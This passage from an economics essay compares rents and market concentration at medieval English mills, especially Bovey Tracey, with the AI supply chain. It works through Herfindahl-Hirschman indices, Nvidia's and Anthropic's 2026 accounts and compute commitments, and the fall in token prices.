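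Even the total number of mills is uncertain. The Mills Archive's *Milling* reports Langdon's estimate of ten to fifteen thousand in England around 1300.

### Squared shares

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of all the sellers' market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

For example, three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI accelerators. Akimitsu reports that the largest has about 57% of the market and that the index is 4,174. Shares of 22% and 21% for the other two would fit:

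57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with many tiny sellers scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives the largest firm extra weight, and here it accounts for more than three quarters of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which for this memory is 2.4. Since 2023, American antitrust agencies have called a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, down from 2,500 under their 2010 guidelines.

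The result depends heavily on who counts as one owner. Lucas estimated that on the eve of the Black Death the Church held about 5,200 of England's roughly 12,000 powered mills, or 43%, including mills for processing cloth. If the Church were a single owner, it would add 1,849 points to the index, enough on its own to make milling highly concentrated by today's American standard. But its mills belonged to many separate bishops, abbeys and priories. If 500 of them had held equal shares, they would have added about 4 points in total.

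*Mills and the politics of water management*, a chapter on north-western Iberia between 900 and 1050, notes that research on various parts of Europe has found individual mills with several owners and shared use.

### From models back to machines

Akimitsu calculated the index for most steps in the AI supply chain. The table's figure for models is for a single day, 20 July 2026, and the others are for 2025. For accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the largest firm's share, which is 86%. The index is therefore between 7,396, if the remaining 14% is split among very small sellers, and 7,592, if one rival holds all of it.

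| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three largest) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three largest) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | about 86% (Nvidia) | 7,396 to 7,592 | about 1.3 |
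| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Packaging joins the processor and its memory into a working accelerator. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits on a chip.

Concentration is lowest where customers buy models and highest several steps further back in the supply chain, but it does not rise at every step. The five largest makers of chip-factory equipment together hold 70% of their market, and if they were equal in size they would contribute only 980 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. ASML is one of several large suppliers in that market, but it is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

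Akimitsu argues for drawing each market narrowly, around a step for which buyers have few or no substitutes. That makes sense for lithography, because a factory that lacks the machine cannot print those circuits with another tool. It is more debatable for packaging, because the 90% figure refers to CoWoS, TSMC's own process, and we would expect TSMC to have most of that. Whether CoWoS is a chokepoint depends on how easily chip designers could use another company's method, and TSMC's market share is little evidence of that.

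The cloud market may instead be too broad, because it includes computers that host websites and payroll systems. Akimitsu also uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity. A lab that needs 10,000 accelerators next month may find that fewer than seven companies can supply them, but those may include companies with very small shares of the overall cloud market, such as CoreWeave.

Nvidia's 86% share of accelerators is an analysts' estimate. If the estimate counts only chips that are sold, it leaves out those Google has made for its own data centres. Nvidia's share of all accelerators in use would then be lower than 86%, but its share of the accelerators other companies could buy would still be 86%.

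Minerals are further back still in the supply chain, and Akimitsu calculates their index by country. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, for a score of 9,804. This score is not comparable with those in the table, because ten Chinese refiners of equal size that shared the whole market would score 1,000 as firms and 10,000 as a country. The country's share matters when a government controls exports, as China's does for gallium, but it does not show that the refiners charge a monopoly price.

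The mineral figures show that much of the concentration comes from where companies built refineries. The concentration index rises from 6,114 for mining to 8,649 for processing in graphite, and from 5,054 to 8,100 in rare earths. Copper mining is spread widely and scores only 1,206, but copper refining scores 2,584. Akimitsu concludes that other countries could reduce the concentration by building refineries.

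### Why counts of the model market disagree

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the index for AI models at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, the latter nearly twice Akimitsu's 1,150. Over those three years, OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek went from zero to 13% within 18 months.

A few months of change can't explain a gap this wide. OpenAI's 34% share alone adds 1,156 (34 squared) to the score, slightly more than Akimitsu's total for the whole market. In Akimitsu's data, the largest provider has 19% and every other provider has less than 16%.

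Akimitsu's shares come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send requests to many companies' models. Its traffic does not include chats in a model maker's own application or requests from companies that buy directly from a lab. Developers who use a routing service presumably want to be able to switch between models, so they probably spread their requests more widely than other customers do. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, but that share may not hold for all use of AI. Akimitsu calls the measure a snapshot of a single platform, not a census.

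Du also used OpenRouter, but to collect the prices of 318 models. The other data Du describes are records of how developers trained their models and a list of 62 milestone prices. None of these sources includes company sales, so the basis for the market shares is unclear. OpenAI's larger share would fit a market that included direct sales.

The unit of measurement could also make a difference. Suppose one lab sells 20 million tokens at $5 per million and another sells 80 million at 50 cents per million. The second lab has 80% of the tokens, but the first has $100 of the $140 in revenue, or 71%, so which lab leads depends on the measure. The index is 6,800 by tokens and about 5,900 by revenue. Revenue is the more useful measure for studying rent.

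The index also depends on how models are counted. Akimitsu reports an index of about 490 for 2025, based on the number of frontier models each developer released. This measure gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it. If developers are grouped by country, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the data, and American organisations released 68.

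Du and Akimitsu also use different thresholds. Du describes 2,086 as moderately concentrated, which was correct under the 2010 guidelines. Under the current guidelines, from 2023, Du's model market is highly concentrated and Akimitsu's is not.

Du's figures are probably more reliable for the trend in concentration than for its level, as long as the method stayed the same throughout. They show the market becoming less concentrated, but mainly because OpenAI lost market share to a few large rivals. In early 2023 OpenAI's share accounted for 4,225 of the 4,558 points, and all other firms accounted for 333. By early 2026 the other firms accounted for 930. The four largest firms still had 81% of the market, down from about 95%.

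### Local monopolies and shared suppliers

A market can look dispersed nationally while every customer faces a monopoly. If 1,000 villages of equal size each have one mill, each mill has 0.1% of the national market, and the national Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10. But if nobody can grind their grain outside their village, every household faces a local index of 10,000.

Ambler and Langdon's 40% has the same limitation. It fits a country where most households could choose between a lord's mill, a tenant's mill and a hand mill, but it also fits one where 40% of households had no choice and the rest never used a lord's mill. Lords would have had much more power over the toll in the second country.

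Distance to the next mill also mattered. Van der Beek (2010), in *Political fragmentation, competition, and investment decisions*, studied this in Ponthieu, in northern France, between 1150 and 1250. She used economist Steven Salop's model, in which customers spread around a circle weigh each seller's price against its distance. A ruler could restrict mills in his own territory but had less power to limit competition from mills beyond it. She calculated that this competition significantly reduced rulers' income from watermills, and argued that dividing the region among more rulers led to more investment in building mills. A lord with the only mill on his land might therefore have had much less than monopoly power if the border was close.

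American markets showed a different mismatch between national and local figures. Akimitsu cites a study by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues which found that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell. This can happen when a national chain opens a shop in a town that already has a competing one, which increases the chain's national share but gives the town's shoppers another choice.

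Geography matters less for AI models than it did for mills, because a request can reach a data centre on another continent in a fraction of a second. A software company in Devon has much the same choice of models as one in California, although there are some countries where a provider refuses or is forbidden to operate.

That choice may be narrower than it looks. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or accelerator supplier. Suppose five labs each have 20% of the market, for an index of 2,000. If three rent computing from one cloud company and two from another, the index for the clouds is 5,200. If both clouds use only Nvidia's accelerators, the index for accelerators is 10,000. A customer who dislikes one lab's prices can move to any of the other four, but a rise in the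 price of accelerators would raise costs at all five. Five competing mills on one stream would have been in a similar position if somebody else had controlled the water upstream.

The real supply chain is less extreme than this, partly because Google has its own accelerators. Still, Nvidia's 86% share is a better guide than the model index to how many independent sources of computing the competing models rely on.

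Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration sometimes rises because efficient firms win customers from worse ones. Nvidia's 86% share does not show whether buyers prefer its chips or cannot easily switch. Likewise, a lord's mill might have ground all of a village's grain because a court decreed it or because there was no other mill within five miles.

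## What owners earned, from manorial rents to company accounts

A large market share does not show how much its owner earned. Nvidia publishes its profits every quarter, but no accounts survive for the mills at Bovey Tracey, so Winter reconstructed their finances from court testimony. Fourteen suits over the mills reached the Court of Exchequer between 1599 and 1722, thirteen of them about suit of mill. Witness statements survive for eight. She also used papers from other courts and two surveys of the manor.

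The Exchequer and Star Chamber, another royal court, heard testimony from 140 people. Clothworkers were the largest group, followed by farmers. Only twelve witnesses were women. Both sides claimed to be protecting the poor, but no poor people testified. Witnesses cited sums to support their side, and a miller who wanted a rival shut down had reason to exaggerate his losses. Winter chose Bovey Tracey partly because it is so well documented, and she does not present it as typical. Its rents may have been higher than most, since people presumably fought hardest over valuable mills.

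### What the millers paid

The rents are probably more reliable than the witnesses' other figures, because two people agreed on each rent. The table also lists the mills' values from the two surveys.

| Date | Pounds a year | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1590s | £40, or £38 when corn sold for less than 4 shillings a bushel | Miller's rent |
| Early 1600s | £52 | Miller's rent |
| 1615 | £60 | Survey value, before the miller's wages |
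| 1660s and 1670s | £124 (48 shillings a week) | Miller's rent |
| 1680s | £150 | Miller's rent |
| 1722 | £110 | Survey value |

The Crown gained almost nothing from this growth. Its fee farm was £4 6s 8d in the 1590s and had risen by only 6s 8d by the eighteenth century. As a share of the miller's rent, it fell from 11% to about 3% in the 1680s. A charity, the Blue Maid's Hospital in Exeter, gained more. Under two seventeenth-century lords, it came to receive £50 a year from the mills. After both payments, a lord who received £150 in the 1680s kept about £95 before repairs. In the 1720s the charity's trustees told the court that their £50 depended largely on people keeping up their duty to the mills.

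The owner's costs are less certain. One estimate put repairs at £90 for the three years up to 1601, and another, in 1613, put them at £30 for three years. Leases varied in who had to pay. Suppose that each of the three mills would have cost as much to replace as the third had cost to build, £100, and that the lord paid for all the repairs:

| | Early 1600s | 1680s |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's rent | £52 | £150 |
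| Repairs | £10 to £30 | £10 to £30 |
| Ordinary return on £300, at 5% to 10% | £15 to £30 | £15 to £30 |
| **Left for the lord, the Crown and the charity** | **−£8 to £27** | **£90 to £125** |

The mills may have yielded no economic rent in the early 1600s, but they almost certainly yielded some by the 1680s. Even if every cost in the table had doubled by then, between £30 and £100 would have been left. The table leaves out lawsuits, which one lord said had cost him £500 by 1613, more than nine years' rent at £52 a year.

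Court decrees do not explain most of the increase. The duty lapsed under the three lords who held the manor from 1618, and nobody revived it until the 1680s. Witnesses remembered people using other mills freely in those years, yet the rent more than doubled. Higher corn prices may explain some of the increase, since the miller took his pay in grain. The nearest rival mill, at Pullabrook, was also out of use from the 1620s to the 1680s. The lord won another decree in 1691, but the survey of 1722 valued the mills at less than the rent of the 1680s. A survey value may not be comparable with a rent, and by 1722 people could buy ready-ground meal in the market. Still, the lack of a nearby rival seems to have been worth at least as much to the lord as the decrees.

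### The rival at Pullabrook

Witnesses in 1689 said that Bovey Mills made £100 to £120 a year. They said that Pullabrook, which had no monopoly, had been worth £18 to £20 and was by then worth less because the lord was enforcing suit of mill again. Winter concludes that the duty was worth defending in court. That seems right, but the gap of £80 to £102 between the two sets of mills is much too large to be the value of the monopoly.

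Size could explain most of the difference in profit between Bovey Mills and Pullabrook. Pullabrook had cost its first owner about £67 to build. Three mills at £100 each would have cost four and a half times as much, and four and a half times Pullabrook's profit is £81 to £90. That leaves a difference of £10 to £39. Bovey Mills also had an older site, in use since before 1086, and tenants who had to repair the weir. On the other hand, Pullabrook's owner ran the mills himself, so part of his £18 to £20 was pay for his own work.

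Pullabrook had already lost business to Bovey Mills by 1689, so using its profit from that year would widen the gap further, but it would also count the same grain twice, as Bovey's gain and as Pullabrook's loss. The witnesses may also have used "profits" loosely. According to statements from the same case, the miller was paying £150 in rent, which is more than their £100 to £120. Perhaps they meant roughly what the lord had left after paying the charity and the Crown.

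The Bovey millers told the court that Pullabrook and the other rivals would take between £2 10s and £13 6s 8d of toll from them each year. The millers had an interest in giving a high figure, yet their estimates were far below £80. But the estimates cover only the customers they expected to lose. If everyone had been free to leave, the millers might also have had to lower the toll for those who stayed.

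### Ten bushels a week

The rent can also be compared with what the toll brought in. Parish officers and others estimated that the inhabitants used 160 bushels of grain a week. At a toll of a sixteenth:

160 bushels ÷ 16 = 10 bushels a week

10 bushels × 4 shillings × 52 weeks = 2,080 shillings = £104 a year

A miller who paid £52 would then have handed half his toll to the lord. The other half had to cover his living, his helpers, any repairs his lease made him pay for, and, if he collected grain from customers, horses, which one miller said cost £10 a year.

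The three figures come from different dates. The 160 bushels is an estimate from around 1600, the toll comes from witnesses in the 1680s, and the 4 shillings is the price at which the miller's rent changed under the 1590s lease. The calculation also assumes that everyone used Bovey Mills. If a quarter of the grain went elsewhere, the toll was worth £78.

The rent of the 1680s looks hard to pay on these assumptions. Ten bushels a week is 520 a year, which would have had to sell at about 5s 9d each to cover £150. The miller needed higher corn prices, more grain or a larger toll. Customers in the 1680s accused the millers of taking about a thirteenth, which would have given them 640 bushels a year. Bidding for the tenancy may have pushed the rent so high that an honest miller could not make a living.

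By the time of the 1722 survey, mills brought in nearly a quarter of this lord's income from the manor. That share was unusually large, since fourteenth-century mills in south-west England averaged about 8% of manorial revenue. The difference may partly be due to the sale of the manor's copyholds, which would have reduced its other income.

### Nvidia's quarter

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 74.8%. Its revenue had doubled from a year earlier, and its gross margin had risen from 73.4%.

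Gross margin does not deduct spending on research, marketing or administration. These operating expenses came to $9.2 billion, leaving Nvidia an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue. Nvidia has little factory depreciation because other companies manufacture its chips. Its economic rent is what remains of the operating profit after subtracting an ordinary return on capital and an allowance for risk.

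An ordinary return on investment and compensation for risk probably don't account for all of Nvidia's profit, which is $77.5 billion a quarter, or $310 billion a year at that rate. If investors want 15% a year from a risky business, $310 billion would be an ordinary return on about $2.1 trillion, which Nvidia would take 56 years to spend at its current level of operating expenses. The quarterly profit would also cover a quarter's expenses for eight more companies that each spent as much as Nvidia and earned nothing, and it is hard to think of eight failed chip designers of that size.

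A large part of the profit is economic rent, but it need not be monopoly rent. When demand for accelerators grows faster than factories can make them, the price rises even if there are many sellers. A designer whose chips do more work per dollar of electricity can also charge more without excluding competitors. Rent from a shortage should fade as factories expand. One year of steady margins during a boom is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and margins over a few years of plentiful chips would be better evidence.

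Nvidia's suppliers may also earn rent. Nvidia's direct cost of sales was about $29 billion, including payments for chip manufacture and memory. Nvidia records all of this as a cost, even if its suppliers are earning high profits too.

### Anthropic's 85% margin

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, on 26 October and amended it a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the results. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, although it made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

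Most of the change came from the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on computing booked at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, the company would have made about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the operating margin before staff share awards and charitable charges fell from 19% to 15%.

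These results are very different from the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. An 85% margin would be higher than Nvidia's. The number matches a gross margin that one can work out from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers in the first half at $2.4 billion:

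($16.28 billion − $2.4 billion) ÷ $16.28 billion = 85%

This margin leaves out the computing that Anthropic uses to develop models, a much larger expense that Kahn puts at $9.7 billion. Including it brings the computing bill to $12.1 billion and leaves 26% of revenue. That total may be too high, however. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a computing bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which would put the first quarter's at $6.5 billion, well above that quarter's revenue of $4.7 billion. Yet according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, revenue had already overtaken computing costs by then. If the $9.7 billion covers all computing, 40% of revenue was left. Either way, including model development cuts the 85% margin by more than half, before salaries are deducted.

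Whether to subtract all research spending is debatable, because much of it goes toward models that are not yet on sale. Suppose a lab spent $4 billion on the model it now sells, is spending $10 billion on the next one, and takes in $12 billion after the cost of serving customers. Its accounts show a profit of $2 billion, although the current model has earned $8 billion more than it cost. If the lab could stop developing new models and keep its customers, much of the $8 billion would be rent. But if customers would leave for a rival's newer model, competition forces the lab to spend most of that gain on new models to stay in business.

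The filing has some signs of that competition. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic also warns investors that it might have to lower its prices further.

Paying past investors a return would take little of Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion. A 30% annual return on that, to allow for the risk, would be $3 billion. The second quarter's profit would cover this if it continued for a year, but the company made a loss in the third quarter. Anthropic has needed so little of its own capital because other companies pay for most of its data centres.

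### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Press reports disagree about how much Anthropic owes for computing in the years ahead. On the day of the filing, Forlini put it at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Kahn at up to $750 billion. Tully counted $630 billion the next day, and Mowshowitz came to roughly $800 billion. A week later Rijo reported $895.4 billion, while Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gave a much smaller sum. The latest total is in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things:

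| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing from all major suppliers | Kahn |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and the rest for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases | Tully |
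| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and leases of chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

Kahn's total of $389.9 billion for four suppliers is the sum of $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX, whose data centres run on Nvidia chips. Sean leaves out SpaceX and uses a later figure for Google, $121.3 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by 30 June Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

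Anthropic does not have to pay all of this soon, and it may be able to cancel some of it. Tully reports that $441 billion, or 70% of his $630 billion, is non-cancellable. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The first year's payments are slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would bring in over a year at the third quarter's pace, so its revenue has to keep growing if it is to pay its staff as well.

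These totals are what suppliers will receive, but they are a poor guide to the suppliers' profit because most of the money will go on buildings, chips and power. Anthropic carries the risk because it owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines, while its own customers mostly pay by use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, those customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business.

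The miller at Bovey Tracey also owed a fixed sum, 48 shillings a week in the 1660s, however much grain arrived. But when the lord enforced suit of mill, the miller's customers had to use his mill. Anthropic has also taken on fixed payments, but its customers can go elsewhere. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it plans for growth near the bottom tenth of the range it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

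### The cloud companies' share

In the amended filing, Anthropic also told investors that its short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar computing under its multi-year contracts. This premium may be a scarcity rent, which cloud suppliers can charge because a lab that runs short of computing has few alternatives. It may also compensate suppliers for the time that machines kept free for short bookings stand idle. If the premium is mostly a scarcity rent, it should shrink as new data centres open.

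A cloud company's overall profit margin is a poor guide to what it earns from AI, because it includes website hosting and other older services and depends on how long the company expects its accelerators to last. Suppose a company pays $12 billion for accelerators that bring in $5 billion a year, and spends $1.5 billion a year on power and staff. If the accelerators last six years, they lose $2 billion of value each year, and the company makes $1.5 billion, a margin of 30%. If they last three years, they lose $4 billion a year, and the company makes a loss of $500 million. Nobody can be sure how long the accelerators will last until they are several years old.

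Much of what a cloud company spends goes to its suppliers. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. If Nvidia supplied half of that equipment at its average margin, $30 of every $100 spent on the data centre would be Nvidia's gross profit.

Cloud companies can also profit from the labs as shareholders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have large investments in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, Amazon invested $8.0 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, loans the lender can exchange for shares. In its filing, Anthropic warns that these companies may put their own computing needs first and may learn things about its business that help them compete with it. A mill lord who shared in his tenant's profits would have had less reason to care whether he was paid in rent or tolls.

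Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases equipment for data centres that partners build and manage. Forlini reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic expects this capacity to be cheaper in the long run, and if cloud companies have been earning rent on its business, some of the saving would come out of that rent. But Anthropic still needs someone to supply the chips. The largest partner, the chip designer Broadcom, is offering up to $42 billion in financing.

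### Who keeps the surplus

Anthropic keeps far less of its revenue than Nvidia does. The table includes its best quarter of 2026 so far, when Rijo puts its revenue at $11.6 billion:

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Anthropic | Quarter to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 8% |
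| Anthropic | Quarter to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |

For now, the chip designer earns the surplus. Anthropic looks more like the millers, who dealt with the customers and passed on much of the money. In its profitable second quarter, it spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and kept 8 cents as operating profit. By the rough estimate above, the Bovey miller may have passed on about half his toll. The two shares are similar partly by coincidence, because computing suppliers must spend much of what they receive on chips and power, while the lord in the 1680s had only three mills to maintain.

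The money also comes from different sources. The lord's rent came out of grain that people had brought to the mill. Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter were more than six times Anthropic's revenue, and even with other labs included, buyers of accelerators seem to rely heavily on investors' money, profits from older businesses and the hope of future sales. If those sales never come, the companies that bought the chips will bear the loss, because Nvidia will already have been paid.

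Investors do not expect Anthropic to stay in the miller's position. Tully reported before the listing that they were likely to value it at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion. A 10% return on $1.8 trillion would be $180 billion a year, more than two and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. Some of that could come from growth in a competitive market, but such a high price makes more sense if investors expect Anthropic to keep a large margin for a long time.

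Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half comes from the same expectations. Mowshowitz explains that the company's rising value made its convertible notes worth far more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The increase was a gain for the people and companies who held the notes.

This makes future rent hard to find in company accounts. If Anthropic later earns a monopoly rent, shareholders who bought at a $1.8 trillion valuation may get only an ordinary return, because they paid for the rent in advance. Much of the rent will have gone to earlier investors, including the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing.

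## What users paid in tolls and token prices

Accounts show what owners kept, but customers judged a mill by how much meal they got back. Winter points out that the usual toll at Bovey Tracey, a sixteenth of the grain (6.25%), was the same as the normal rate Langdon found across southern England in the fourteenth century. In the 1680s, customers accused the millers of taking a thirteenth (7.7%). The extra 1.4% of the grain would have raised the miller's take by 23%.

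Custom set the miller's toll. Under a thirteenth-century text known as the Statute of Bakers, millers were to follow the custom of the kingdom and take a twentieth or a twenty-fourth of the grain (5% or 4.2%), depending on the strength of the watercourse. The usual toll was higher, at a sixteenth (6.25%), and the Mills Archive notes that northern millers tended to take more still. Custom therefore did not hold tolls down to the official rate, but it did make them hard to raise openly, because a lord who claimed his customers by ancient custom could hardly announce a new toll.

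Surviving documents seldom include the toll rate unless someone was disputing it, so they probably overrepresent excessive tolls. Even so, contemporaries were suspicious of millers. In the 1520s, after describing the different ways of taking toll, Fitzherbert wrote that "the mylner wyll be no losers".

### A pound in every bushel

Bartholomew Prowse, a Bovey Tracey baker, told the court in the 1680s that the rival mill at Pullabrook took a pound less from every bushel. He said the saving over a year would pay the rent of his house.

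Prowse's claim can be checked roughly. A bushel of wheat weighs about 60 pounds by the modern standard, though local bushels varied. The customary toll of a sixteenth would be 3.75 pounds and the alleged toll of a thirteenth would be 4.6, so the difference is close to the one pound Prowse described. Pullabrook may have been charging the customary rate while Bovey Mills took a thirteenth. Or perhaps Bovey Mills took a sixteenth and Pullabrook took about a twenty-second.

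Winter does not say how much Prowse baked. If Prowse ground ten bushels a week, he would have saved 520 pounds of grain a year. At 5 shillings a bushel, that grain would have been worth a little over £2, a believable rent for a small house. But Prowse was not a neutral witness, because he testified for Pullabrook's owner, and in 1706 he sat on a borough jury that denied knowing of any duty to use the lord's mills.

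### Paying in bad service

A lord could also gain from captive customers by giving them less service for the same toll. In the 1590s a Bovey miller collected the bakers' grain every Wednesday and Saturday. The lord won his first decree in 1599, and by 1602 a baker's wife was telling the court that the collections had stopped. After that the millers collected grain only from places outside the manor, where people were not obliged to use the lord's mill. The lord complained that competition from Pullabrook had forced him to offer even this service.

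The horses and men needed for collections cost about £10 a year, nearly a tenth of the estimated toll. Bakers, who seem to have ground twice a week, now had to do the carrying themselves. This is stronger evidence than most of the complaints because the lord's own account also shows that only people who could leave got the service.

Other complaints are supported only by one side's account. In 1599 John Pinsent said the mill had kept corn he needed for his household. Nicholas Sampson said he waited so long for the mill in the 1680s that he had to buy bread, and a baker said he could not supply his customers on time. A weaver complained of spoiled corn. A servant, Susanna Sparke, said she saw the miller Roger Derry trying to carry off about two pecks (half a bushel) of malt, the proper toll on eight bushels.

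The inhabitants also claimed in 1601 that the millers had treated them worse since the decree. A monopoly could be expected to have that effect, but the inhabitants were asking the court to overturn the decree. Charles Manne, a witness in 1690, thought some people would complain however honestly the miller dealt with them. The lords did respond to some complaints, and in the 1610s Nicholas Everleigh dismissed several of his millers over them.

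Rival mills also competed on service. To win customers, the owner of Chudleigh Mills lent money to Bovey bakers and bought one of them ale, and a Bovey miller admitted to lending money too. The toll therefore doesn't include everything that people paid or got back at different mills.

### How a token bill adds up

AI companies publish their rates, so their prices are easier to find than the multure was. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million tokens of input, the text a model reads, and $40 per million tokens of output, the text it writes. Cached input, which the provider has stored from an earlier request, cost 40 cents per million tokens, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Output costs more because a model writes tokens one at a time but can read many at once.

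Suppose a company sends a model a 50,000-token contract and gets back a 2,000-token answer. It pays 40 cents for the input and 8 cents for the output. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the company pays for those as output too, and the bill rises from 48 cents to 88. A second question about the same contract is cheaper because rereading the stored text costs 2 cents instead of 40.

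### The price of last year's ability

Du compared 62 prices from between 2020 and 2026. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents in February 2025, a 600-fold fall. Du then divided the models into three groups and fitted a curve to 60 of the prices:

price after *t* years = starting price × e^(−λ*t*)

Here λ is the rate of decline, and the time a price takes to halve is 0.693 ÷ λ.

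| Group | Prices in the group | Time to halve | Variation the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid-range | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Du concludes that prices in the two cheaper groups have halved in less than the two years associated with Moore's law for computer chips, while flagship prices follow no steady trend. A statistical test places the sharpest change in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents.

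Du defines the groups largely by price, so they are a poor way to track the price of any particular ability. A flagship costs more than $5 and an economy model less than 50 cents, so a model can leave its group by getting cheaper. Some placements are also inconsistent. For example, Du names GPT-4 as a flagship but uses its $30 price to illustrate the mid-range decline.

A better method is to find the cheapest later model that matches an old one. Du reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. The price of work at GPT-4's level therefore fell at least 300-fold in 23 months, halving about every three months. None of Du's curves falls nearly that fast.

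Over the same 23 months, the price of the newest top model rose. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens, two and a half times GPT-4's launch price. Customers who needed the best model available were then paying more than ever, even though a model with the abilities of 2023 cost almost nothing.

### List prices in 2026

Top-tier prices were lower in 2026 but changed in steps. In June, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 at $10 for input and $50 for output, double the price of its Opus models according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The September version kept those prices, but Anthropic cut the charge for cached input by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic then cut its main prices on November 9, and OpenAI cut its main prices on November 17.

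| Prices per million tokens | Earlier in 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, input and output | $10 and $50 | $8 and $40 | −20% |
| Claude Fable, cached input | $1.00 | $0.20 | −80% |
| GPT Astra, input and output | $10 and $50 | $8 and $40 | −20% |
| GPT Astra, cached input | $1.00 | $0.40 | −60% |
| GPT Sol, input and output | $4 and $20 | $2 and $10 | −50% |

Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, points out that the two labs' top models had the same main prices before and after the cuts. Two sellers in close competition might match each other's prices, but so might two sellers who each know that the other will follow and see no gain in going lower. The matching prices alone do not show which is happening, although a 20% price cut within eight days is more encouraging than a matching rise would have been.

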